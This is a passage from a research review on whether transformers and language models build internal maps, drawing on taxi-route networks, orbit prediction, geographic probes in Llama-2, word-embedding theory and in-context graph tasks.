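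| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

The random-walk network scored much better on every measure, but it still failed the compression test half the time. Its compression score was perfect when continuations were a single move long, so the failures appeared only with longer continuations.

To visualise the problem, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk network generated. Their algorithm used real streets as long as the directions were legal. When a direction was illegal, it invented a street that let the route continue for as long as possible. The reconstructed map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. About a fifth of the network's routes had failed, so for comparison the researchers corrupted correct routes at the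 same rate by changing random directions. The map reconstructed from these was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors weren't just occasional random slips. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from recovering Manhattan's street map.

### A second look inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk network and reached a different conclusion. They averaged the activations at each intersection and subtracted the overall average to get one vector per intersection. With these vectors, they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time.

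They then edited the network's representation of the taxi's position. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they subtracted the vector for its true intersection and added the vector for a different intersection, also one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then predicted the move that leads from the new intersection to the destination. It never predicted that move without the edit, and predicted it in 8% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

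The network also encodes streets. Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's vector, gave the network a move and checked which intersection's vector grew most. That intersection was the correct neighbour for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested. A probe for the neighbour in each direction was right 89.2% of the time, even at intersections left out of its training. This is good evidence of a transition graph, though their description of the map as "highly faithful" fits the intersections better than the streets.

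Unlike the small grid networks, this one uses its record of past positions to work out its current position. Erasing that record cut the accuracy of decoding the current intersection from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing the record of past moves barely changed it. A separate component represents the direction to the destination. Without it, the network still made legal moves but reached distant destinations only 23% of the time, down from 94%.

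The reconstructed map looked so bad because the network can confuse one intersection with another. It stores more than 4,500 intersection vectors mostly within 244 dimensions, so the vectors overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, another intersection's vector can become stronger, and the network may choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection. This happened mainly on rides that had already taken at least 60 moves and were still at least 20 from the destination. Such situations made up only 0.1% of training-style rides and 5.4% of test rides, but 57.4% of the rides that left the street network ended in one. The errors would therefore follow a pattern, unlike the random changes in Vafa and colleagues' noise control.

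Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar vectors, which makes many of these confusions harmless. If the network confuses two such intersections, its next move is still legal, and it can use the record of earlier positions to correct the mistake.

The compression test had a similar weakness. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the network's activations gave the correct shared intersection after both histories. The failures arose later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept adding the correct intersection's vector throughout the test, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of generated rides with an illegal move fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. Some failures remained, so losing track of the position may not explain every failure.

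The networks trained on shortest paths still did poorly in these tests. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the shortest-path network and 17.1% in the one trained with traffic. The street probes were right 23.5% and 12.2% of the time, respectively. Both networks did track the direction towards the destination.

Changing the training objective can improve a network's map without improving navigation much. Teoh and colleagues train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which in theory pushes that state towards a belief state. When Beckmann and colleagues applied this method to a smaller network trained on random walks, accuracy on the street probe rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but success under detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports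 that training a network to predict several tokens ahead improves compression on the Manhattan routes.

Studies of maze-solving transformers also suggest that these networks can form maps. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that the networks represent mazes linearly, and Spies and colleagues used interventions to show that the networks rely on such representations.

### Orbits and new tasks

A network might have a map that helps it predict moves but doesn't help with other tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by giving trained networks new tasks with little data. One test used a street of five stops like the one above. They gave each stop a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network briefly on a few labelled histories and checked whether other histories ending at the same stop received the same label. Although both networks tested had predicted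 legal moves 100% of the time, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

Their main experiment trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The transformer predicted the forces poorly, and a program that searches for formulas to fit its predictions found a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The program found the correct law every time for a comparison model that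 received the true masses, positions and velocities.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn et al., 2026) traces part of this failure to the input format. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, with a randomly initialized vector. It therefore had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so imperfectly: a linear probe for the coordinate had an R² of only 0.86. This inaccuracy makes forces hard to compute, because they depend on distance.

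Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. With 100 past positions as input, the network encoded the shape of Kepler's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the Newtonian force less well (about 0.9). With only two past positions, it encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse less well. The network with the longer history predicted more accurately, even though it encoded the force less well.

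This reply doesn't refute all of the original result. Liu and colleagues used probes, which don't show that the network would apply the force to a new task. Their sun also exerted the same pull in every simulation, so the force depended only on position, whereas the masses varied in the original solar systems.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests require. A probe or a single edit can succeed if the network has a map and uses it in familiar situations. The compression test requires the network to track its position through long and often unfamiliar continuations. Learning a new task from a few examples is harder still, because further training has to build on the map instead of on some other feature that happens to fit. The Manhattan random-walk network passes the first kind of test but does only moderately well on the compression test.

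A network that groups places by their legal moves may have learned only that grouping, or it may also have a detailed map, so the grouping can support either view. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues found that networks often treated different Othello boards with the same legal moves alike, and took this as a sign that the networks had learned just enough to predict the next move. In the taxi network, the grouping appeared early in training and largely remained after the network had learned to tell individual intersections apart.

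The training routes also matter. On a random walk, the possible next moves depend mainly on the walker's position, so a network that loses track of position predicts less accurately. A network trained on efficient routes can apparently do well by tracking only direction and approximate location, until a detour leads somewhere those routes rarely go.

The random-walk taxi network also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-path network. The network trained on shortest paths with traffic is a closer comparison, since it was the same size as the random-walk network and had 31 million routes. Its street probe was right 12% of the time, compared with 89% for random walks. The threefold difference in data seems unlikely to explain that gap by itself.

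## The geography of the Earth inside language models

The taxi networks learned one city from routes through it, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text, which mentions many places but rarely gives their coordinates. Several groups have nevertheless recovered recognisable world maps from language models' activations. They disagree about whether this shows that the models have a map or only that texts about neighbouring places use similar words.

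### Latitude and longitude in Llama-2

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, found only limited geographic information in the language models of the time, though the largest did best. They suggested that models could learn geography from higher-order co-occurrence, in which two words never appear together but appear with the same other words.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, repeated the search on Llama-2, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They collected the names of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places around the world and fitted a ridge probe to the model's activations for them. They did the same for places in the United States and in New York City, and for dated items such as 37,539 historical figures. On names left out of the probe's training, R² was as follows:

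| Model | World | United States | New York City | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe raised the best world score only to 0.926, so a linear probe found nearly all the information that the nonlinear one did. Asking for the latitude and longitude in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy. Some individual neurons also tracked location or date. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model". They conjectured, but did not test, that these ingredients belong to a fuller causal model that the network uses for prediction.

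Gurnee and Tegmark also pointed out a weakness in the method. A model might represent location only through a yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could then assign each feature the latitude and longitude of that country's centre and produce a world map that the model itself doesn't have. To check, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training. They scored each place by the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than the place itself, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. For the 70B model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right spot. They called this weak evidence for a real map, because features for larger regions could produce the same result.

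### Why word statistics produce a map

Text contains a good deal of geographic information. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative locations of cities from counts of how often words occur together. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later showed that the method also works for a fictional place, recovering the layout of Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why this happens. Their proofs concern static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it. Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j appear in the same short stretch of text. The embedding depends on a table with the entries

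Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is zero if the two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Embedding methods such as word2vec in effect fit vectors so that their dot products reproduce this table. With a limited number of dimensions, they keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

The theory assumes that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the things the words name. April and June, for example, appear together as often, relative to chance, as September and November, because both pairs are two months apart. In a simple version, the months are numbered from 0 to 11, and M is 1 for a month paired with itself and halves with each month of separation, counting the short way round the year. Each row of M is then the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved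 to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves.

To see why, give each month j the value cos(30°j), a wave that rises and falls once a year. Multiplying by M replaces the value at month i with a weighted sum over all the months. The months d steps before and d steps after month i have the same weight, C(d), so together they contribute

C(d)[cos 30°(i − d) + cos 30°(i + d)] = 2C(d) cos(30°d) · cos(30°i)

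Every such pair contributes a multiple of cos(30°i), and so do month i itself and the month opposite it. The sum is therefore the original wave times a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. In this example the eigenvalue is about 1.98, and the matching sine wave has the same one. Waves that repeat two and three times a year have smaller eigenvalues, about 0.98 and 0.61. The largest eigenvalue, about 2.95, belongs to a flat pattern that disappears when we subtract the months' average vector.

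The strongest remaining pair gives month i coordinates proportional to (cos 30°i, sin 30°i), which places the twelve months evenly around a circle, with December next to January. The weaker waves add ripples to the circle in other dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues found this circle in static embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. In the embeddings, "May" is out of place because "may" is also a verb. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence that doesn't wrap around. The curve has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia's heavy coverage of those years breaks the symmetry.

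Cities and states are spread unevenly over two dimensions, so their eigenvectors have no simple formula and must be computed numerically. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built a table in which each entry depended only on the distance between two states' centres. The table's strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia embeddings, a text-embedding model and Gemma. The match was qualitative, and the researchers had to set aside Gemma's strongest pattern, which picked out states with two-token names such as New York.

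Slow waves also explain why linear probes work so well. Longitude increases steadily across the map, and a probe can approximate that slope by adding up waves. For an idealised map of evenly spaced places, Karkada and colleagues proved a limit on the probe's squared error that roughly halves each time the number of wave components quadruples. A few slow waves are therefore enough for a rough map, but fine detail requires many more.

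Karkada and colleagues tested whether the months form a circle only because texts often mention two of them together. They set every month–month entry in the Wikipedia table to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle and in the right order. The information came from the rest of the vocabulary, since words such as "ski" appear more often with December and "beach" with August. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

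The theory also accounts for this. If the time of year affects how often many words appear, the main eigenvalues grow with the number of those words, so changing 144 entries among the months hardly affects the strongest eigenvectors. Karkada and colleagues expect the same for geography, where many words besides place names belong to particular regions. However, they derived the theory for static embeddings. Language models adjust each word's vector to its context, and applying the theory to them relies on the observed match.

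### How much static embeddings recover

Static embeddings can reproduce part of the Llama-2 result. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to the same place names, with the same training and test split, but represented each name by the average of its words' static vectors. R² was between 0.50 and 0.59, depending on the embedding, compared with the 0.88 to 0.91 reported for Llama-2. For year of death, it was 0.42 to 0.57, compared with 0.79 to 0.84.

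An averaged vector can't show which of several places with the same name is meant. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. The table covers the places that have one. The middle column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions once each country's average has been subtracted:

| Representation | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Median error |
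|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, identified place | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B (language model) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The Wikipedia vectors for identified places match Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large mistakes can lower a model's score even when most of its predictions are much closer. The Wikipedia vectors also have an advantage, because the place is already identified, whereas a language model has to work it out from the name.

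R² is a poor measure of detail below the level of countries. Always guessing the average location of the correct country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2 70B's scores. Barenholtz found that most of the language models' advantage over static embeddings came from putting places in the right country.

Another of his results suggests that Llama-2 represents more local detail than the table shows. He removed from Llama-2 7B's activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, then trained a new probe. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The first probe presumably did worse because it learned mainly to predict differences between countries, which account for most of the variation in the coordinates. When he also removed what the activations shared with the static embeddings, the correlations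 fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. The word-level baseline therefore leaves much of this local ordering unexplained.

When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, every representation did worse than always guessing the average location. Llama-2 7B had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, compared with −0.52 and −0.89 for GloVe. This test is very demanding. When the Americas are left out, for example, the probe has to predict longitudes far west of nearly all its training data. If the model encodes location as waves, a linear probe fitted to part of the globe may not work on the rest, even if the model's layout is correct.

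Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding can't distinguish a map from word associations, not that language models lack maps. He didn't test any model larger than Llama-2 7B, and his comparison can't show whether models use the information that probes find. Averaging word vectors ignores word order, so it probably understates how much information word associations can provide.

### Is a map made from word statistics still a map?

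A model's map of the Earth can still be a map even if it came from word counts. A surveyor's map also starts as a table of measurements, and word counts are a crude measurement of the Earth because people tend to mention nearby places together. However, if static embeddings count as input, much of the model's map might not count as learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. Whether the embeddings count as input is debatable, because they are themselves learned from text.

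A model's ability to use its map matters more than the map's origin. A model needs only country labels to say which country Lyon is in. It needs more than that to say whether Lyon is north of Marseille, but it could have memorised that fact from text. Better evidence that the model uses a map would be correct ordering of obscure places within a region, or sensible answers about a newly introduced place. The most convincing evidence would be an edit to a city's internal coordinates that changed the model's answers about distances and directions to match.

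### Local detail and newer models

Llama-2's maps were worst within a single city, and more recent models also do much better with countries than with cities. *GPSBench* (2026) asked 14 models to name the place at given coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 96.5% of the time, the right province 72.9% and the right city 23.0%. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 81.1%, 61.2% and 12.9%. Accuracy should fall somewhat, since there are far more cities than countries. Adding random noise to the coordinates had little effect, which suggests that the models hadn't simply memorised coordinate strings.

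Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied geography within individual cities. They gave three open models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B) coordinates in Los Angeles or London, asked them to describe each location, and compared the answers with Airbnb listings. Before any extra training, gpt-oss and Qwen did worse than randomly chosen descriptions, and Gemma did only slightly better. This may be partly because the models had not learned how such listings are written. But when they grouped locations in Los Angeles by the models' activations, the groups were scattered almost at random across the city.

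Chu and colleagues then trained the models on some areas and tested them on others. In the new areas, the models generally did better when given the location as a continuous code, which is similar for nearby points, than as digits. The difference was small. In Los Angeles, gpt-oss scored 0.552 with the code and 0.533 with digits on a measure of similarity to the real description, while copying the four nearest listings scored 0.521. For places in the training data, digits worked slightly better overall, probably because an exact coordinate is a convenient label to memorise. They therefore recommend testing memory and generalisation separately.

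A different method suggests that models may store regions as well as coordinates. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of features, only some of which are active at once. They applied it to Mistral-7B's activations for about 20,000 place names in Britain and Northern Ireland, Italy and four US states. One feature was active across Wales, which the prompts named. Another was active across southern Italy, although the prompts gave only the town and its province. A third was active for big cities, including London, New York and Milan.

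Of the 32,768 features, only about 150 were active for any of the names, and 67 of those, more than two-fifths, had a clear spatial pattern. Features for southern Italy or for big cities are what one would expect if the model sorts places into overlapping groups, but they don't rule out finer coordinates. De Sabbata and colleagues did not test whether Mistral uses any of these features.

### Adding new cities

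Testing whether a model's map extends to new places requires knowing what the model has already seen. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) controlled this by training small transformers on geometry problems about 5,075 real cities. Each city appeared only as a code, as in "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", so the models could not use word associations such as language or climate. The seven tasks included distances, angles and whether two lines between cities cross.

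Linear probes recovered the cities' coordinates from most of the models trained on a single task. Park also found a world map without a probe, by plotting the activations of a model trained on all seven tasks along the directions in which they varied most. Such a map is less surprising than one learned from ordinary text, because the answers to the tasks were computed from the coordinates.

Park then added Atlantis, a set of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and trained the seven-task model further on one task that included them. If the model had placed the new cities on its map, it should have been able to use them in the other tasks too. Training on angles helped with the other tasks, but training on distances helped only with distances. When Park trained on several tasks together, some of those tasks made the model worse at using the new cities in other tasks.

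So a map that a probe can read may still be hard to extend. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), a later study of the same set of cities, suggests that the map's shape is one reason. When the researchers added each city's true coordinates to the model's activations throughout training, the score for generalisation after further training rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates, giving each city a consistent but wrong location, the score stayed at 0.17.

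### Editing a city's location

When Gurnee and Tegmark held one "time neuron" in Llama-2 7B at different values, the model changed the decade in which it said a song, film or book had appeared. For location, they only switched neurons off. Switching off one of these worsened predictions most where the next word was "Europe", as in sentences about the oldest cities or highest mountains in Europe. Switching off a neuron that detects European places but isn't part of a map could have the same effect.

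Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, adjusted a city's activations in two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa, until a probe gave a different latitude and longitude. In one test, they moved Tokyo's coordinates towards those of Buenos Aires in GPT-Neo and used a separate classifier to predict the country from the model's last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the classifier's prediction.

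Chen and colleagues also had GPT-Neo complete sentences saying which country a city is in. Moving the internal coordinates closer to the true ones raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points. Moving them away lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. They took this as evidence that the model uses its coordinates, and suggested that the gain was small because the model was already near its best. But an edit can make the coordinates arbitrarily wrong, so the edits that moved them away may have pushed the activations far outside their normal range and damaged the model in other ways. Because countries differ in their coordinates, an edit along the probe's directions may also have changed a separate representation of the country.

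Similar edits can change other numbers. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024), Benjamin Heinzerling and Kentaro Inui changed activations along a single direction and found corresponding changes in the numbers that models gave for facts such as a person's year of birth. The edits also had large side effects, perhaps because some directions encode numbers in general. Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model compares two people's positions along such a direction when asked who was born earlier.

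In the Manhattan network, replacing the taxi's internal position usually changed the taxi's next move to suit the new position. It is still unknown whether language models use their internal positions for places in the same way. None of these studies shifted a city's internal position a short way within its own country and then checked whether the model's answers about distance and direction changed to match.

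## Spaces and graphs described in a prompt

Language models learn the layout of the Earth during training and store it in their weights. A prompt can describe a layout that exists nowhere else, such as the rooms of an invented building. The model then has to work out the layout from the prompt, so any map it forms must be in its activations.

### Familiar words on an unfamiliar grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a random walk over the grid, in which each word is a neighbour of the one before, and measured how much probability the model gave to valid next words. They also tested rings and honeycomb lattices, as well as four other Llama and Gemma models.

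They averaged each word's activations over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the walk grew longer, the plot came to look like the grid. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were on opposite sides. Their activations were close together in layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite by layer 26.

To measure the match, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

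E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation vector of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose four words form a line, apple–sand–bird–milk, and each has a single activation. If the activations are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, counting each link once. If they are 0, 3, 1 and 2, it is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. Identical activations would have zero energy without representing anything, so researchers often divide by the same sum over all pairs of words. That sum is 20 in both cases here, which gives 0.15 and 0.70.

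Park and colleagues proved that if activations minimise this energy while still varying in several directions, their values along the two strongest directions form slow waves across the graph. Similar waves arrange the months in a circle. Plotting the activations along these two directions reproduces the ring or grid.

The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly. Larger grids needed longer walks. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) repeated the 4×4 experiment and found that accuracy reached about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) found that the activations of four other models best matched a grid after anywhere from 100 to 1,550 words.

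An old layout can remain alongside a new one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the usual Monday-to-Sunday circle remained in the two strongest directions, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model still predicted the scrambled neighbours.

### Copying as an alternative explanation

Park and colleagues suggested that the model learns the graph's structure and then uses it to predict. In a small test, they set the last word's position along the two strongest directions to that of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the edit.

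Arditi argues that the model mostly copies earlier steps of the walk. If "apple bird" appeared earlier, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears, and this is always a valid step. Language models have a well-known mechanism for this, called an induction circuit, which consists of two kinds of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the word after it, and induction heads use this to find what followed the current word earlier in the walk.

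Park and colleagues rejected copying as an explanation because accuracy rose too slowly. By their formula, a perfect copier on a 25-word grid would be right 98% of the time after 100 words. But this doesn't rule out a copier that needs several examples of each link.

Switching off the four strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 90% to 60%, and switching off 32 lowered it to 40%. Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%. The grid was still visible in the activations with the 32 induction heads off, so a model can have the grid-like geometry and still predict badly.

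The grid disappeared when Arditi switched off the previous-token heads instead. These heads mix each word's activations with those of the word before, which is always a neighbour on the grid. If the words on a long ring start with unrelated random vectors of equal length, and each vector has the average of its two neighbours' vectors added to it, adjacent words end up with a cosine similarity of about 2/3 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Words two steps apart have a similarity of about 1/6, and more distant words remain unrelated. On the 4×4 grid, one round of mixing was enough to produce the grid-like plot. Mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the model, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

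The geometry may still contribute to the predictions. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) removed the three dimensions that contained most of the geometry, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random dimensions had no effect. But the removed dimensions may also help the model tell the words apart, which copying requires too.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks over a grid and a ring whose nodes were the same words. With equal amounts of each, Llama-3.1-8B represented the two graphs in separate, perpendicular sets of dimensions. Adding a "grid minus ring" direction to the activations made the model favour grid neighbours, while adding random directions did not. Inserting late-layer activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt promoted links that were absent from the ring prompt. But the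 grid prompt contained those links, so the inserted activations may have just carried the answer across. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies and infers structure.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against pure copying. The prompt described a walk on a hidden 4×4 grid. Each place on the grid had four related words, such as four animals, and the walk showed one of them at random. The researchers left some valid word pairs out of the walk, but Gemma-2-27B still preferred those pairs to invalid ones. A model that copied by matching words with similar meanings could also do this, and the researchers didn't intervene on the activations.

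### Using the map for another task

Lepori and colleagues gave models a task they couldn't solve by copying adjacent words. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of an unstated rule, such as pairing each word with the word two places below it on the grid. The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On 4×4 grids, open models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families were right about 40% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three words that don't appear in the six examples or the question.

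When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%, so the rule wasn't the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues concluded that maps formed from a walk are largely "inert". They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before answering. These did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids.

More recent work shows that better prompts and newer models can overcome much of this problem. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, with the words arranged differently, followed by pairs that showed the rule. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested, even when the examples used differently shaped graphs.

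In three Qwen3 models, a linear probe recovered the graph about equally well with and without the worked examples, but the examples moved the graph's representation into different dimensions. Relative to erasing random dimensions, erasing this representation did more damage when the examples were present. The examples therefore seem to help the models use a representation they were already forming.

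Part of the gain came from elimination. When Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the final walk, which destroyed the information about the graph, the Qwen3 models did almost as well as before. Stronger models did clearly worse on shuffled walks. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1 Terra scored above 80% when given 32 examples and an intact walk.

### Objects in described scenes

A prompt can also describe a layout, as in "The cup is above the table." Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, 2025) gave a small Llama 3.2 model sentences like this and trained linear probes on its activations to identify the spatial relation. The probes were almost perfect. They then reduced the activations to a few dimensions, where "left" and "right" pointed in nearly opposite directions, as did "above" and "below". Adding the vectors for "above" and "right"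 gave a vector in almost the same direction as the one for "diagonally above and right", with an average error of 6 degrees across four such combinations.

In the full activations, the average error was 67 degrees, so the geometry describes only a small part of what the model represents. The probes' success is also less impressive because the prompt contains the word "above". Tehenan and colleagues also edited the activations along these directions and concluded that the model uses them. They counted an edit as successful if the output contained the intended relation, so an edit that only made the model more likely to write "above" would also count.

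In another study, language models had to reach a goal in a grid world described in text. They succeeded more often and took more efficient routes when positions were written as Cartesian coordinates. Some units in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B tracked the agent's position regardless of the format and were also active during unrelated spatial tasks, but this evidence is only correlational.

### CogEval and its successors

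Other researchers test only what models do with a described map. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, took six graphs from experiments on people and described them to eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 1. The descriptions used rooms, social ties or related objects. The original experiments had used videos or images, so the models had probably not seen the questions in training.

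In one prompt, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which contains $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which contains $50, so the best first choice is room 2. The prompt then changes the connections so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 leads to room 5. Room 1 is now the better choice, but the model has to combine two parts of the description to work this out. Other prompts open a shortcut, or block a door and offer a detour.

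The models did well on some simple graphs, where remembering a described route was enough. On others they invented links, went round in loops or took needlessly long routes.

Newer models do much better on comparable tests. *Before We Trust Them* (2026) tested whether models could mark a valid route, not necessarily the shortest, on a complete grid map. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on images of mazes and gave some of them the same mazes as text grids. *MindTopo* (2026) is a harder benchmark of reasoning and planning about topology, including whether one thing encloses another.

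| Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Complete grid maps | GPT-4o | 80% on easy maps, 0% on harder ones |
| Complete grid maps | GPT-5 | 100% at every level |
| Maze images | GPT-5.5 | 96% |
| Maze images | Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% |
| Mazes as text grids | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% |
| *MindTopo*, reasoning | GPT-6 Astra | 60% |
| *MindTopo*, planning | GPT-6 Astra | 50% |

On the easiest level of *MindTopo*, GPT-6 Astra scored 76% on reasoning and 82% on planning, while people scored 94% and almost 100%. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 24% on reasoning and 20% on planning across all levels.

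### An internal map or a search on the page

High scores on mazes don't show that a model has an internal map. According to *From Pixels to BFS*, models typically turn the image into a text grid and then try out paths step by step in writing. BFS stands for breadth-first search, which lists every square one step from the start, then every square two steps away, and so on until it reaches the exit. Each step requires only checking which neighbouring squares are open, because the written list records the squares already reached.

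The models used between 1,096 and 22,818 tokens per solved maze, a task people do quickly. They went back to building a grid and searching it even when the prompt told them not to. Claude Opus 4.7's rise from 31% to 90% suggests that its main difficulty was reading the image rather than finding the route.

A model that searches this way can still find detours and shortcuts. But the map is in the prompt, so it may not count as learned under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition.

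Limiting the written reasoning is one way to separate the two, though results so far are mixed. When Lepori and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning to 128 tokens, it often did worse at both predicting neighbours and applying rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better with no written reasoning.

GPT-6.1 Terra's score above 80% is better evidence of an internal map, because the model had to answer immediately and the prompt contained only a walk, not a drawn grid. But the task required only two steps across a small graph, and Matsutani and colleagues ran their erasure tests on open models, not on GPT-6.1 Terra.

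## Whether prediction can produce a causal model

A network may need a map to predict a walk, because the next step depends on where the walker is. It is less obvious that prediction could ever require a causal graph, because two systems whose causal arrows point in opposite directions can produce exactly the same data. Judea Pearl has argued that networks trained on passively collected data can learn only associations, the lowest level of his hierarchy. Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers out of reach for such networks but that researchers have accomplished with explicit causal models.

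### What observations leave open

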